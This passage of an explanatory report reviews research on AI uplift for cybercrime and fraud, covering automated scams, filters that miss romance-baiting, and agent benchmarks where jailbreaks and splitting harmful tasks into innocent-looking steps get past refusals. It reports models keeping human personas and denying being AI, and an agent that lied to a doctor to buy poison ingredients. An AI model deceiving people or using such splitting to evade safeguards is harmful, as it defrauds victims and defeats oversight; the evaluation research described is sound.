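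Despite the high compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk from this use as moderate. They consider how much damage would follow if attackers adopted a tool and how likely attackers are to adopt it, which depends on whether it cuts costs, allows many more targets, lowers the skill required or helps to evade defences. They judge that a chat assistant speeds up learning and routine work but doesn't allow dramatic scaling or large savings, and that the user still needs technical knowledge to apply the answers.

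That rating is based on argument, since nobody in the study carried out an attack or recorded the hours saved. The 100 requests also leave out some stages, including getting into a network and moving from one machine to another. Still, the reasoning separates help from automation more clearly than the compliance rates do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say their assessment would change if freely available tools automated the work that ransomware gangs do after breaking in, because this would save labour and let gangs attack more targets. They also want evaluators to report costs, and cite a 2024 estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI did the tasks it could manage for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour.

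### Novices with and without the model

Neither test compared people who had a model with people who didn't. Che, Poveda and colleagues did both kinds of test in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code. The researchers chose eight cyberattack tasks that such a person might try. They split each into harmless-looking substeps, had experts confirm that the substeps were feasible, and gave them to ten models from four families.

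The models rarely refused, even though they recognised the safety problem when the researchers tested for that separately. A model that can identify a harmful task may therefore still help with its individual stages. Most of the models also produced functionally complete code. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, gave the output closest to being usable without changes.

Che and colleagues then recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, some with AI-generated code and some with only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks. This comes close to measuring step uplift directly, with completed steps as the outcome.

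The evidence is fairly weak, though. In a second analysis, which compared results task by task, a participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks. An effect of about one step is plausible, but it could be much smaller.

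The weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, part of this gain would have appeared anyway, because some low scorers had done worse than they usually would. Even so, we would expect this pattern from capability uplift.

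To measure throughput, a study would have to count hours and targets as well as completed steps. Someone who finishes a task with the model's help might need a whole day to repeat it on the next target, or might be able to run the same code against thousands of targets.

### When the model does the work

Poor results with a chatbot can be a bad guide to what an agent will do. In an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, people worked for up to eight hours on hacking challenges with chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the uplift from AI was not statistically significant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using simple instructions that contained no real expertise. Claude Code solved each one in under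 an hour, for less than $20 in total, and needed a person's help only when a process hung. The agent ran on newer models than the chatbots did, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools. The challenges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

Fraud has a similar gap between advice and action. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, points out that the AI Security Institute's test measures the uplift to a human scammer, not whether a model can complete the scam itself. Squire had ten current models play a seller who asks for money in advance, and 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations ended with a payment, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. The buyers were also models, designed to be persuadable, so the payment rate can't be applied to people. But eight of the ten models took part in almost every conversation, doing the talking that a human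 scammer would otherwise have to do.

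## What have studies of automated scams found?

In some scams, talking to victims is most of the work, and the organisers use hundreds of people to do it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this work AI already does, and how much more it could take over, in romance-baiting. In these scams, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text message, usually for weeks or months, and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. The researchers interviewed people who had worked in these scams, ran a week-long experiment on trust, and tested whether safety filters detect this kind of fraud.

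### Who does the work in a scam compound

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold trafficked workers in guarded compounds. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The insiders described work divided roughly like an assembly line. Low-level workers send out mass messages, drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical, and spend weeks gaining the trust of the rest. They then hand each promising victim to a senior colleague, who takes the victim's money. The paper's main text attributes this account to all 145 insiders, while its appendix counts 127 who described systematic handovers. Even with the lower count, this is one of the best-supported findings from the interviews.

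The researchers used insiders' accounts, and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel, to work out who did what in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them (87%) worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so handled the final extraction, management, money laundering and technical systems.

The paper's abstract describes this 87% as labour "readily susceptible to automation". The 7.7-fold limit on output per worker given earlier is based on this estimate. But the figure is a share of the headcount in one division, and nobody has tested how many of those workers' tasks a model can do. Some of the tasks go beyond text, such as registering social media accounts with purchased identities and occasionally appearing on a video call. If humans still had to do a fifth of the work in these two stages, the limit would fall from 7.7 to 3.3.

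The senior staff could also limit the gang's growth. If the people who extract the money are already busy, automating the other 260 jobs will cut the gang's labor costs but won't bring in more money. To grow, the gang would have to train more senior staff, automate their work too, or give them only the richest victims. Insiders described the final stage as too important to leave to a machine, since one mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

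The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. In the 34 interviews from then on, every insider reported using ChatGPT in daily operations. Workers pasted in rough drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages they didn't speak, or had the model draft a reply from the chat history. In each case the model helped with a single step, and a person copied text back and forth. The AI Security Institute's grading scales would largely miss this kind of routine help.

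Automation was much rarer. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders mentioned trials in which a model wrote opening messages or helped one worker answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard that some gangs had automated first contact, but no insider reported that trust-building or an entire scam had been fully automated.

### Whether machines are cheaper than coerced workers

Insiders said the main barrier to automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either cost. Low-level workers are unlikely to have known the price of model access, and survivors can only describe a compound as it was when they left.

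A newer study suggests the opposite. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams with AI agents in a synthetic online environment and compared the cost with that of human labour in scam centres. Very small models couldn't run the scam on their own, and the leading models' safeguards blocked it. However, mid-sized open models ran the scam without refusing and made it more than 90% cheaper.

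Both accounts could be right for their time. If model access cost twice as much as a worker's upkeep in early 2025, and the price then fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, it would be a few per cent of that upkeep by the end of 2026. The saving per victim is harder to estimate, because a cheap automated conversation saves money only if it persuades real people about as often as a worker would, and tests in a synthetic environment can't show whether it does.

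Recent reporting also suggests that the interviews are already out of date. The Associated Press investigation *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a trafficked worker in Myanmar who chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, using software built on American AI models. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, though most presumably got little more than an opening message. A human still ran these conversations, but the earlier insiders had mentioned only small trials of anything on this scale. iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), a Polish news article about a report by Anthropic, describes more automated dating scams, in which AI talks to the victims and a person steps in only briefly, as an "authenticity layer".

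### A week of conversation with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can gain a stranger's trust as well as a person can. Volunteers texted with two partners for seven days. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online and let them believe that both partners were human. One partner was a university employee, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both followed the same general plan, based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a proxy for signing up to a fake investment platform.

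Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the AI partner a higher overall trust score than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such studies if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI partner also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences were not statistically significant. When the AI partner suggested an app, 46% of volunteers installed it, compared with 18% for the human partner.

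These percentages mean that ten of the 22 volunteers installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The p-value of 0.007 is for the trust scores, and the evidence on installations is weaker. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of that evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If even one of them did not, p is at least 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

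A more basic problem with the comparison is that the human partner always recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, each with a different reason for asking. Some of the volunteers, who came from a university community and its networks, may have found the productivity app more useful. The researchers could have separated the effect of the app from the effect of the partner by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers.

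The human partners were also an easy baseline to beat. They had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work, while a scammer in a compound may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues say that a real gang could probably do better than their human partners did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI agent can gain trust than that it outperforms a criminal at doing so.

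The AI partner may have succeeded partly because it was more attentive. Volunteers described it as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. It's hard to tell whether their trust in it caused the extra messages or resulted from them. The gap might have been smaller if the human partners had been equally attentive, but a worker holding dozens of conversations at once can't be.

The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. In a real scam, many targets never reply or lose interest within days, so the experiment can't show how many of them an AI agent would keep. Ten enrolled volunteers dropped out, for reasons that the researchers say had nothing to do with the study, so the results cover only people who stayed to the end. A week is also much shorter than most romance scams, though trust-building in a compound only has to last until the handover.

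After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. Several volunteers had doubts during the week but accepted the agent's denials or its excuses for mistakes. Choosing between two partners is much easier than suspecting a machine unprompted. Still, the result suggests that the signs were visible, and that people who know a new contact might be a machine could detect one more often.

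This experiment compared the quality of two conversations, not the labour each would take at scale. A gang with plenty of targets could profit even from an agent less persuasive than its workers. Similarly, Heiding and colleagues' automated phishing was far more profitable than phishing by experts, though it got no more clicks.

### Why message filters miss a friendly scam

A company whose model writes these messages could in principle detect the scam. To test this, Gressel and colleagues used a language model to generate 250 dialogues each of romance-baiting, tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. The romance-baiting dialogues covered only first contact and trust-building, not the request for money. The researchers then ran every message through three filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any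 of its messages triggered a filter.

| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance-baiting dialogues, but always for the wrong reason. In one case, a filter classified a joking compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore counted all these flags as false positives, so every filter had a detection rate of zero.

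The 18.8% probably reflects the length of the dialogues. Each ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, or about 280 in total. A filter that wrongly flags one message in 1,300 would flag about 19% of conversations that long.

A filter that checks one message at a time relies on that message containing something scammers write more often than honest people do. Tax scams contain threats, deadlines and demands for payment, but a message asking whether someone slept well could also come from a friend. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam and scammers send a certain friendly message 10% more often than other people, seeing that message raises the odds of a scam from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. A filter that blocked every conversation containing it would block about 900 honest ones for each scam. By the time anyone mentions money, a senior scammer may have taken over and may not be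 using the model.

Only Llama Guard's results are informative about romance-baiting in particular. The OpenAI and Google tools mainly check for toxic or harmful language, and they also missed all the tax scams. Llama Guard caught most of the cruder frauds, so it more likely missed romance-baiting because the messages were friendly. However, its 97.6% detection rate on tax scams may overstate how well it detects real ones, which may be subtler, because the researchers had the language model write those dialogues with urgent, threatening language. Three human experts checked 40% of the romance-baiting dialogues for realism. The test also covers only filters that software developers can add to their products, and AI companies may find suspicious accounts in other ways.

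Asking the other party whether they are a machine didn't help either. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models to keep up a human persona, then asked each one whether it was an AI in five ways, 20 times each. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission. All three models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier.

### Phone calls

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, automated the final steps of a phone scam. Their agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, spoke to the victim, collected login details and used them on real websites, for instance to move money out of a bank account. The researchers set up each scam and played the victim themselves, as a credulous person who handed over whatever the agent asked for, so the study did not test persuasion. A run counted as a success if the agent reached the intended result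 on the real site, such as transferring the money in the bank scam.

The agents succeeded in 20% to 60% of runs, depending on the scam, and in 36% overall. Each scam was run only five times, so the success counts ranged from one to three, too small a difference to show which scams are easier. Many failures came from misheard passwords and usernames, and speech recognition has had two years to improve since then. A successful scam cost under 75 cents on average, not counting failed attempts. The successful bank transfer cost $2.51. If the four failed attempts each cost as much, the total cost of getting one success was about $12.50.

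*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested persuasion in vishing, or phishing by phone. Its AI system called 240 paid participants who were playing employees of an invented company. A person supplied the phone number and some background, and the system then conducted the whole conversation by itself. An attack succeeded if the participant disclosed a piece of fictitious sensitive information.

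During the automated calls, 52% of participants disclosed the information requested. The rate was 77% among people who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Participants had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them more forthcoming, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either rate alone. It suggests that how well automated calls work depends heavily on how alert people are, and a wave of such calls would make people more alert.

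Together, these two studies automated a phone scam from the greeting to the theft. But neither tested both halves on the same people, so multiplying their success rates wouldn't reliably give the success rate of a complete scam. Someone who gives an invented company's data to a caller in a role-play might still refuse to read out a code from their own bank.

### Research and emails

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues automated the work that comes before contact with a victim. They gave commercial models from mid-2024 access to the web and set them three tasks that use personal data: collecting contact details, writing posts in someone else's name, and writing phishing emails. No one intervened between the initial instruction and the result, but a person would still have had to send the emails and carry out the rest of the fraud.

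For the first task, the strongest GPT-4o agent started with the names of ten universities and correctly identified 570 computer science professors. It found email addresses for 95.9% of them and phone numbers for 71.4%. The researchers counted a detail as found if at least one of five attempts matched what was online. A fraudster would not know which attempt was correct, so the usable share is probably lower. For the second task, other language models judged whether the posts looked authentic, and accepted up to 93.9% of those written by one agent. These judgments mostly agreed with those of human reviewers on a sample, but the study did not show the posts to followers of the impersonated professors.

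The phishing results need the most care. Kim and colleagues had models write emails for each of 60 participants, starting with only the person's email address. They showed the emails in a survey and asked people what they would do, so the highest "click rate" they report, 46.67%, means that 28 people said they would click. When Czybik and colleagues sent automated personalised emails to university staff, 10% clicked. The two studies used different models and different groups of people, so the survey format can't explain the whole gap, but stated intentions are a weak proxy for behaviour.

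The survey is more useful for comparing emails with each other. Web search raised the number of people who said they would click from six to 12 for GPT-4o's emails and from 13 to 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Writing an email took seven to 23 seconds on average and cost less than four cents, in line with other estimates for automated phishing. Web search also weakened the models' safeguards. Without it, GPT-4o and Claude refused to write emails asking for money or login details, but with it they wrote them in most of the settings tested.

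Heiding and Lermen sent real emails to 108 older volunteers. AI only wrote the text, while the researchers got the models to comply, sent the messages and tracked the links. The study therefore tested single-step assistance, although they describe it as an end-to-end evaluation. They counted a click as a success, and 12 people (11%) clicked, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 18%.

Eight of 91 emails from Meta's models led to a click, compared with none of the 73 from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. With so few clicks overall, these results are weak evidence of which model is the most persuasive. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more cautious than usual. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his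 bank had declined the payment.

### Frauds with simulated victims

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by language models. The fraudsters carried out every stage of the fraud. They posted publicly, moved promising users into private chats, built trust and asked for money. A fraud succeeded if a simulated user agreed to transfer money. People designed the simulation and wrote the fraudsters' instructions but did not take part in the conversations.

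When the model DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, 41% of users lost money if the fraudsters could coordinate in secret, compared with 17% if they couldn't. Some of this difference may be random variation, since the paper reports 11%, 12% and 15% for another model, DeepSeek-V3, in what appears to be the same setting. But the 24 percentage point gap is much larger than the spread in those results, so coordination probably helped the fraudsters.

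The simulation also shows that success per conversation is an incomplete measure of harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won over its target in 64% of private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's 60%, but it defrauded only 17% of users, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek fraudsters posted and commented far more and supported each other's posts, so their offers reached more people.

Fraud succeeded more often when conversations could run longer. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded its target in 11% of conversations with a limit of five rounds and in 60% with a limit of 40. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 10% to 77%. Part of this increase may occur simply because a fraudster with more rounds has more chances to ask. Even so, a test that ended after five rounds would have missed most of the successful frauds.

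The percentages don't carry over to people, because they depend on how the victims are simulated. When Ren and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster and changed only the model playing the ordinary users, the share of victims fell from 11% to 4% and then to 1%. In Squire's marketplace test, three types of simulated buyer paid in advance in 87% to 92% of the conversations that the seller model agreed to conduct. A fourth type, who wanted proof that the seller was a real and findable person, did so in 21%. The same model played both seller and buyer in each conversation, so a model could seem safe as a seller merely because the buyer it played was suspicious.

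*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also used simulated victims, lists further ways they differ from real people. Real people react emotionally, know things that aren't in the chat, and do things outside it. A real victim might call a relative before paying, which a model confined to a chat window can't do.

Simulations are better suited to testing whether a model will do a fraudster's work, but the results of the two most recent ones seem to conflict. Francis, Bright and Gallacher found that the leading models' safeguards held up against romance scams, but most of the commercial models in Squire's test played the dishonest seller. The instructions may explain much of the difference. Squire's instructions never mentioned a scam and described what looked like an ordinary sale with a delivery fee. Even so, the seller model identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages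 in 472 of the 1,200 conversations. It still took the money in 133 of those, sometimes after reasoning that it really intended to deliver the furniture.

Squire recorded both whether the model refused and what happened to the buyer's money, and the two measures gave quite different results. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused only three times in 120 conversations. But buyers paid in advance in 90 of the GPT conversations and only 25 of the Opus ones. In most of the other Opus conversations, the model stayed in its role as the seller and agreed to payment on delivery, so the fraud failed without a refusal.

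## How much do refusal tests miss when agents carry out the steps?

Squire could tell a failed fraud from a refused one because the test recorded what happened to the buyer's money as well as what the model wrote. Tests of agents generally need records of this kind. In a question-and-answer test, a grader only has to read the reply. An agent sends emails, edits records and makes payments, so testers also need tools for it to use, an environment they can reset before each task, and checks on what changed while it worked. They also have to decide how to score a half-finished job and how to count an agent that declines only after taking some of the actions.

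### Scoring what an agent does

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built *AgentHarm*, an early test of this kind that later studies often reuse. They wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, then varied the detail and added hints to make 440 versions. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, often in a fixed order. The simulated email tool, for instance, returns a confirmation without sending anything. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows how well an agent does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

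Every task has its own written checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is plausible. Agents get partial credit for passing some of the checks, so an average harm score of 50% could mean that an agent finished half the tasks or did half of every task. A separate judge checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because some refusals come after several tool calls.

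The table gives results for six of the 15 models, without any jailbreak.

| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 20.7% | 73.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 82.0% |

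Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet refused almost equally often, but Claude's harm score was nearly three times as high. Claude was also much better at using the tools on the harmless tasks, which suggests that the gap came from its greater skill. Models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in what they get done. The comparison is slightly rough because a technical fault removed about 16% of the tasks for the Gemini models.

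More recent models show the same problem. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested models current at the start of 2026 on 176 AgentHarm tasks. GPT 5-mini refused 44.3% of the harmful tasks and DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7%, but their harm scores were 16.0% and 38.9%. GPT 5-mini scored about 75% on the harmless tasks. If it had done equally well on every harmful task it didn't refuse, its harm score would have been about 42%, so it must have failed, or held back, in many runs that the judge did not count as refusals. Similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o begin a task and then write a post discouraging self-harm instead of encouraging it. In cases like these, the refusal rate makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

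Refusals can still be the main thing preventing a capable agent from causing harm. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a general jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7% and its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 81.9%, almost exactly its score on the harmless tasks, so the jailbreak hadn't made it worse at the work.

AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say that completing them is not in itself a worrying end-to-end capability. The user sends one message and waits, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much human work the agent saves.

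### When words and actions differ

Models refuse less often as agents than in chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote chat versions of some of their agent tasks, so that a model could complete each one with a single answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent tasks. The two sets were similar but not identical, so differences in wording could explain some of the gap.

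*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares how eight open-weight models respond to the same AgentHarm requests in conversation and when they must act through tools. Refusal rates were between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had to use tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% as an agent. Refusal rates fell in all eight models even when tools were available but the instructions were to reply in words. Instructions that encouraged tool use without supplying any tools had little consistent effect, so the drop came mainly from the presence of the tools and the explicit order to use them. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the information needed for a refusal was present. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also reports a gap between safe text and safe tool use in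 every model it covers.

An agent can refuse and act at the same time. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models a harmful request, the address of a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal. A tester who read only the text would have counted those runs as safe. Fetching a page does little damage in itself, but the same mismatch would matter a great deal if the tool made payments.

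Checking only the tool calls would also miss harmful answers. Mistral-7B fetched the page for just 7.8% of the harmful requests, but when it didn't fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

Agents also sometimes refuse only after starting a task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) ran AgentHarm tasks on four models and separated immediate refusals from those that came after at least one tool call. Late refusals were a small share, but by then the agent might already have gathered information or contacted an outside service. Under AgentHarm's rules, such a run counts as a refusal and can also earn partial credit for harm, so the two measures overlap.

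Hadeliya and colleagues also found that refusal rates can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text. With 200,000 tokens of random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while its score on harmless tasks halved. Grok 4 Fast refused much less often, but it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to a criminal.

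### Misuse that looks like ordinary phone use

AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious, whereas many of those in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) look like everyday phone use. The researchers studied agents that read the screen of a real phone and tap, swipe and type as a person would. They derived 144 basic misuse tasks from laws and officially reported violations, then expanded these into 1,381 versions across 27 commercial apps.

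The large set tested only the agent's first action. For 50 tasks, five agents ran from start to finish on a real phone with live apps. A person approved every action and blocked the last harmful one, such as pressing "send" on an abusive comment. The researchers counted a task as completed if the agent reached that blocked action.

| Agent's model | Refused at first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused on the phone (50 tasks) | Completed on the phone (50 tasks) |
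|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Three of the agents refused more often on the phone than at the first step. Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent may begin a task and refuse partway through, so testing only the first step underestimates refusals. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, which could account for part of the difference. But they drew the 50 tasks at random from a subset of the larger set, and a gap as large as GPT-5.4's is unlikely to be chance.

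Most of the commercial models refused openly harmful tasks more often than ordinary-looking ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks at the first step and 1.4% of online frauds. For Seed-2.0-Pro, the rates were 11.5% and 2.8%. GPT-5.4 was more consistent, at 51.3% and 41.7%. An insult or a threat is visible in the wording of the request, whereas a fraud may only require the agent to post a message or share contact details. Those steps are also easy to do on a phone. In a separate test of 144 tasks scored against recorded solutions, fraud, the category agents refused least, had the highest completion rate for almost every agent.

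The models could often identify tasks as harmful, even though they rarely refused to carry them out. Sun and colleagues asked several models to judge whether each of the 144 tasks was harmful, instead of telling them to do it. Qwen3.5-Plus classified 93.1% of the tasks as harmful and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B classified 68.8%, with almost no false alarms on harmless tasks. As agents, they had refused 2.2% and 0% of the tasks, respectively, at the first step. A question-and-answer test of whether a model can identify misuse would therefore make these agents look much safer than they are.

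In a separate case study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was buying a regulated product that could be an ingredient in a poison. The shop required a prescription, so the agent invented a medical condition, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. Nobody had told it to deceive a doctor. The agent should have refused based on the original request alone, but a test of only that request could not have found the lie, because the agent lied only while carrying out the task.

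Sun and colleagues also timed themselves doing the 50 phone tasks by hand, which gives their study something close to a baseline. They averaged 78 seconds per task, compared with 58 for GUI-Owl and 320 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Speed matters less than it seems, though, because a slow agent that needs no supervision still saves all 78 seconds of human time.

Cost is a better guide. Gemini's fees came to about 21.5 cents per task and Seed's to 3.75 cents. Allowing for failed tasks, each hour of human work replaced would cost roughly $11.50 with Gemini and $2.20 with Seed. Both hourly figures are probably too high, because the fees match a run of 30 steps, the maximum allowed. At the average US wage used in the phishing calculation, both models would be much cheaper than a person, although Sun and colleagues conclude that commercial models have no cost advantage for large-scale misuse. At the Russian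 wage of $5.47 an hour, only Seed would be cheaper.

These estimates assume that the agent can work alone. The phone tests don't show that it can, because a person approved every step. The tests also don't measure volume. For tasks such as reporting someone's posts in bulk, an agent passed if it completed two relevant actions.

### The same task, whole and split

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether an agent that refuses a harmful task will carry out its individual steps. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks set in a simulated company with databases, file storage, a messaging system and code repositories. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, and the rest include data theft, sabotage and harassment.

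Each of seven agents received every task twice, once as a single, openly harmful request and once split into three to nine steps (six on average). The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after each step, so it saw each step without the earlier ones, but they kept the changes it had made to the simulated company. They reset everything before the next task.

They then checked the state of the company against about four conditions per task, such as whether a certain record now existed. Fixed rules decided three quarters of these checks, and a language model helped with the others. A task counted as completed only if the agent passed every check, so the last two columns below are attack success rates. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its steps.

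| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

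When tasks were split, refusals by the first six agents fell from 88.3–96.4% of tasks to 5.5–16.6%, and full completion rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Refusals fell even though an agent had about six chances to refuse each split task and only one to refuse a whole task.

The individual steps gave the agents little reason to refuse. Three separate safety classifiers, given each step on its own, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. If the other 3% were spread evenly across tasks, about one task in six would contain a suspicious step, which is close to the highest refusal rate for split tasks.

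When an agent failed to complete a split task, it had usually made an error rather than refused. Depending on the agent, 67.9% to 97.2% of these failures involved no refusal. Agents sent malformed commands, entered wrong values or misread something from an earlier step. GPT-5-mini made its first error in the final third of the steps 57% of the time.

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. The larger models refused somewhat more often, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute their failures mainly to overthinking. If every task had six steps, each equally likely to succeed, completing 68% of tasks would require a success rate of about 94% per step, and completing 43% would require about 87%. These agents could not retry after a failed check. A system that detected errors and retried might complete many more tasks.

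### What splitting changed

Splitting a task also made it easier, because the agent received the plan one step at a time and no longer had to work out what to do. The jump in completion therefore can't be attributed entirely to getting past the refusals. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% of the whole tasks that it did not refuse, compared with 33% of the split ones, which gives some idea of how much splitting helped. GPT-5-mini completed none of the roughly 30 whole tasks that it did not refuse in each run. Removing every refusal on whole tasks might therefore have raised completion much less than splitting did.

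Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. It refused no tasks but failed to complete any, passing only 5.9% of the individual checks. A refusal test would have ranked it as the most dangerous of the eight models, although it was the least able to do the work.

The safety-trained agents passed checks even on tasks they refused. Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine of the whole tasks but passed 13.7% of all the checks, or about 140. The nine tasks it didn't refuse would normally account for fewer than 40, so most of the passed checks must belong to tasks it refused. Either it took some of the actions before declining, or some of the checked conditions were already true at the start. The published totals can't separate these explanations, which is a good reason to record the environment's state at the moment of refusal.

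The size of the effect also depends on the tasks. DecompBench uses tasks designed to be divisible into harmless-looking parts. It also tests three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an existing set of 365 tasks, and there the changes were smaller. GPT-5-mini refused 46.0% of those tasks when they were given whole and 24.4% when they were split, and its completion rate rose from 32.6% to 48.5%. Many real operations may have a step that can't be made to look innocent.

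Still, agents' refusal rates on whole tasks poorly predicted how many split tasks they completed. Six agents had refusal rates within about eight points of each other, but their completion rates on split tasks differed by almost 26 points. Among those six, the two that refused most also completed least, but Qwen3-Coder-30B refused far fewer whole tasks than any of them and completed the fewest split ones.

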